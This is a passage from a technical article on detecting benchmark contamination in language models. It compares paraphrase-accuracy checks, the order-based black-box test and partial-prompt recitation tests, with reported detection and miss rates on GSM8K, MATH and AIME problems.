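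A verifier without access to the model's probabilities can compare the model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded ones. In Opoku and Banahene's GSM8K leak, scores rose on unseen paraphrases as well as on the original questions, so this comparison detects only the difference between the two gains, about six points. They estimate that it misses 76% of the benefit, with a range of 50% to 113%. In their simulations, their preset rule for claiming contamination flagged a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

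The model clearly benefited from the leak, but tests of this kind did not detect it. A test of the loss on the original text might still have found it.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) avoids the need for controls by using the order of the questions. A model that trained on a benchmark file may give the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. If the order is arbitrary, the published order is no more likely than any other to get the highest probability from a model that did not train on the file, so the verifier can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. But the test only works if the model trained on many questions in sequence. If a trainer picks out five questions and scatters them through the data, there is almost no order to detect.

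### Partial-prompt tests

The mathematical limit does not apply if a model does something with a seen question that it would never do with an unseen one. Reciting a long, unpredictable passage comes close to this, and a single recitation could be convincing. In a partial-prompt test, the verifier gives the model the beginning of a problem and checks whether it continues with the original wording.

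*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) applied this test to seven open models, using 500 MATH problems. The models received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem's words. The test flagged a problem if the continuation matched the missing part exactly or came close, as measured by the words they shared in the same order.

The flag rate depended heavily on how much text was missing. With 60% of each problem given, the looser rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Short endings are often easy to guess, and many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". When given 80% of each recent AIME problem, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly. The rate was still 6.2% for the 2026 exam, which took place after all seven models were released. With 40% or 60% given, there were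 no exact matches on either exam.

Anand also compared each model with models from other families on the same problem. If they all complete the problem, its ending is probably predictable. Excluding flags shared with other families reduced the rate from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 8% to 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from a family with public training data. The remaining signal for the Qwen model was consistent at all three lengths, so the test can detect a model that has memorized a sizeable part of a benchmark.

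Testing for recitation is less suited to finding a handful of questions, because a model must memorize a question much more strongly to recite it than to score higher on it. In the pretraining experiments, four exposures raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but models needed about 100 copies to write out MATH solutions. Hayes and colleagues found a similar gap. Of the 1,000 texts that their method rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but the model was very unlikely to recite any of them. Even the easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Later training can also weaken signs of memorization while leaving some of the gain in score.

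Anand tried to check how often the test misses real exposure in Olmo 3. That model's training data had no searchable index, so he searched for a 15-word passage from the middle of each problem in DCLM-baseline, a public collection of web text, and in the full training data of OLMo 2, the model's predecessor. With 60% of each problem given, the test flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose passage was in the web collection (4%) and 16 of the 163 whose passage was in neither dataset (10%). The flags did not track this measure of exposure.

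The difference in the unexpected direction means little, because a result of one or fewer among the 28 would occur about a quarter of the time even if exposure had no effect on the flags. Which problems were in Olmo 3's training data is also unknown. Its developers removed benchmark questions from the data for the later stages of training but not from the pretraining data, and a search for exact passages misses reworded copies.

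If the model trained on all 28 problems, the test probably detects fewer than one in five such exposures, but if it trained on none of them, the result contains no information about missed exposures. The result therefore shows that a flag is weak evidence of exposure for this model, but it cannot be used to estimate a miss rate. Anand suggests repeating the test on a model whose entire training data is searchable, such as OLMo 2.
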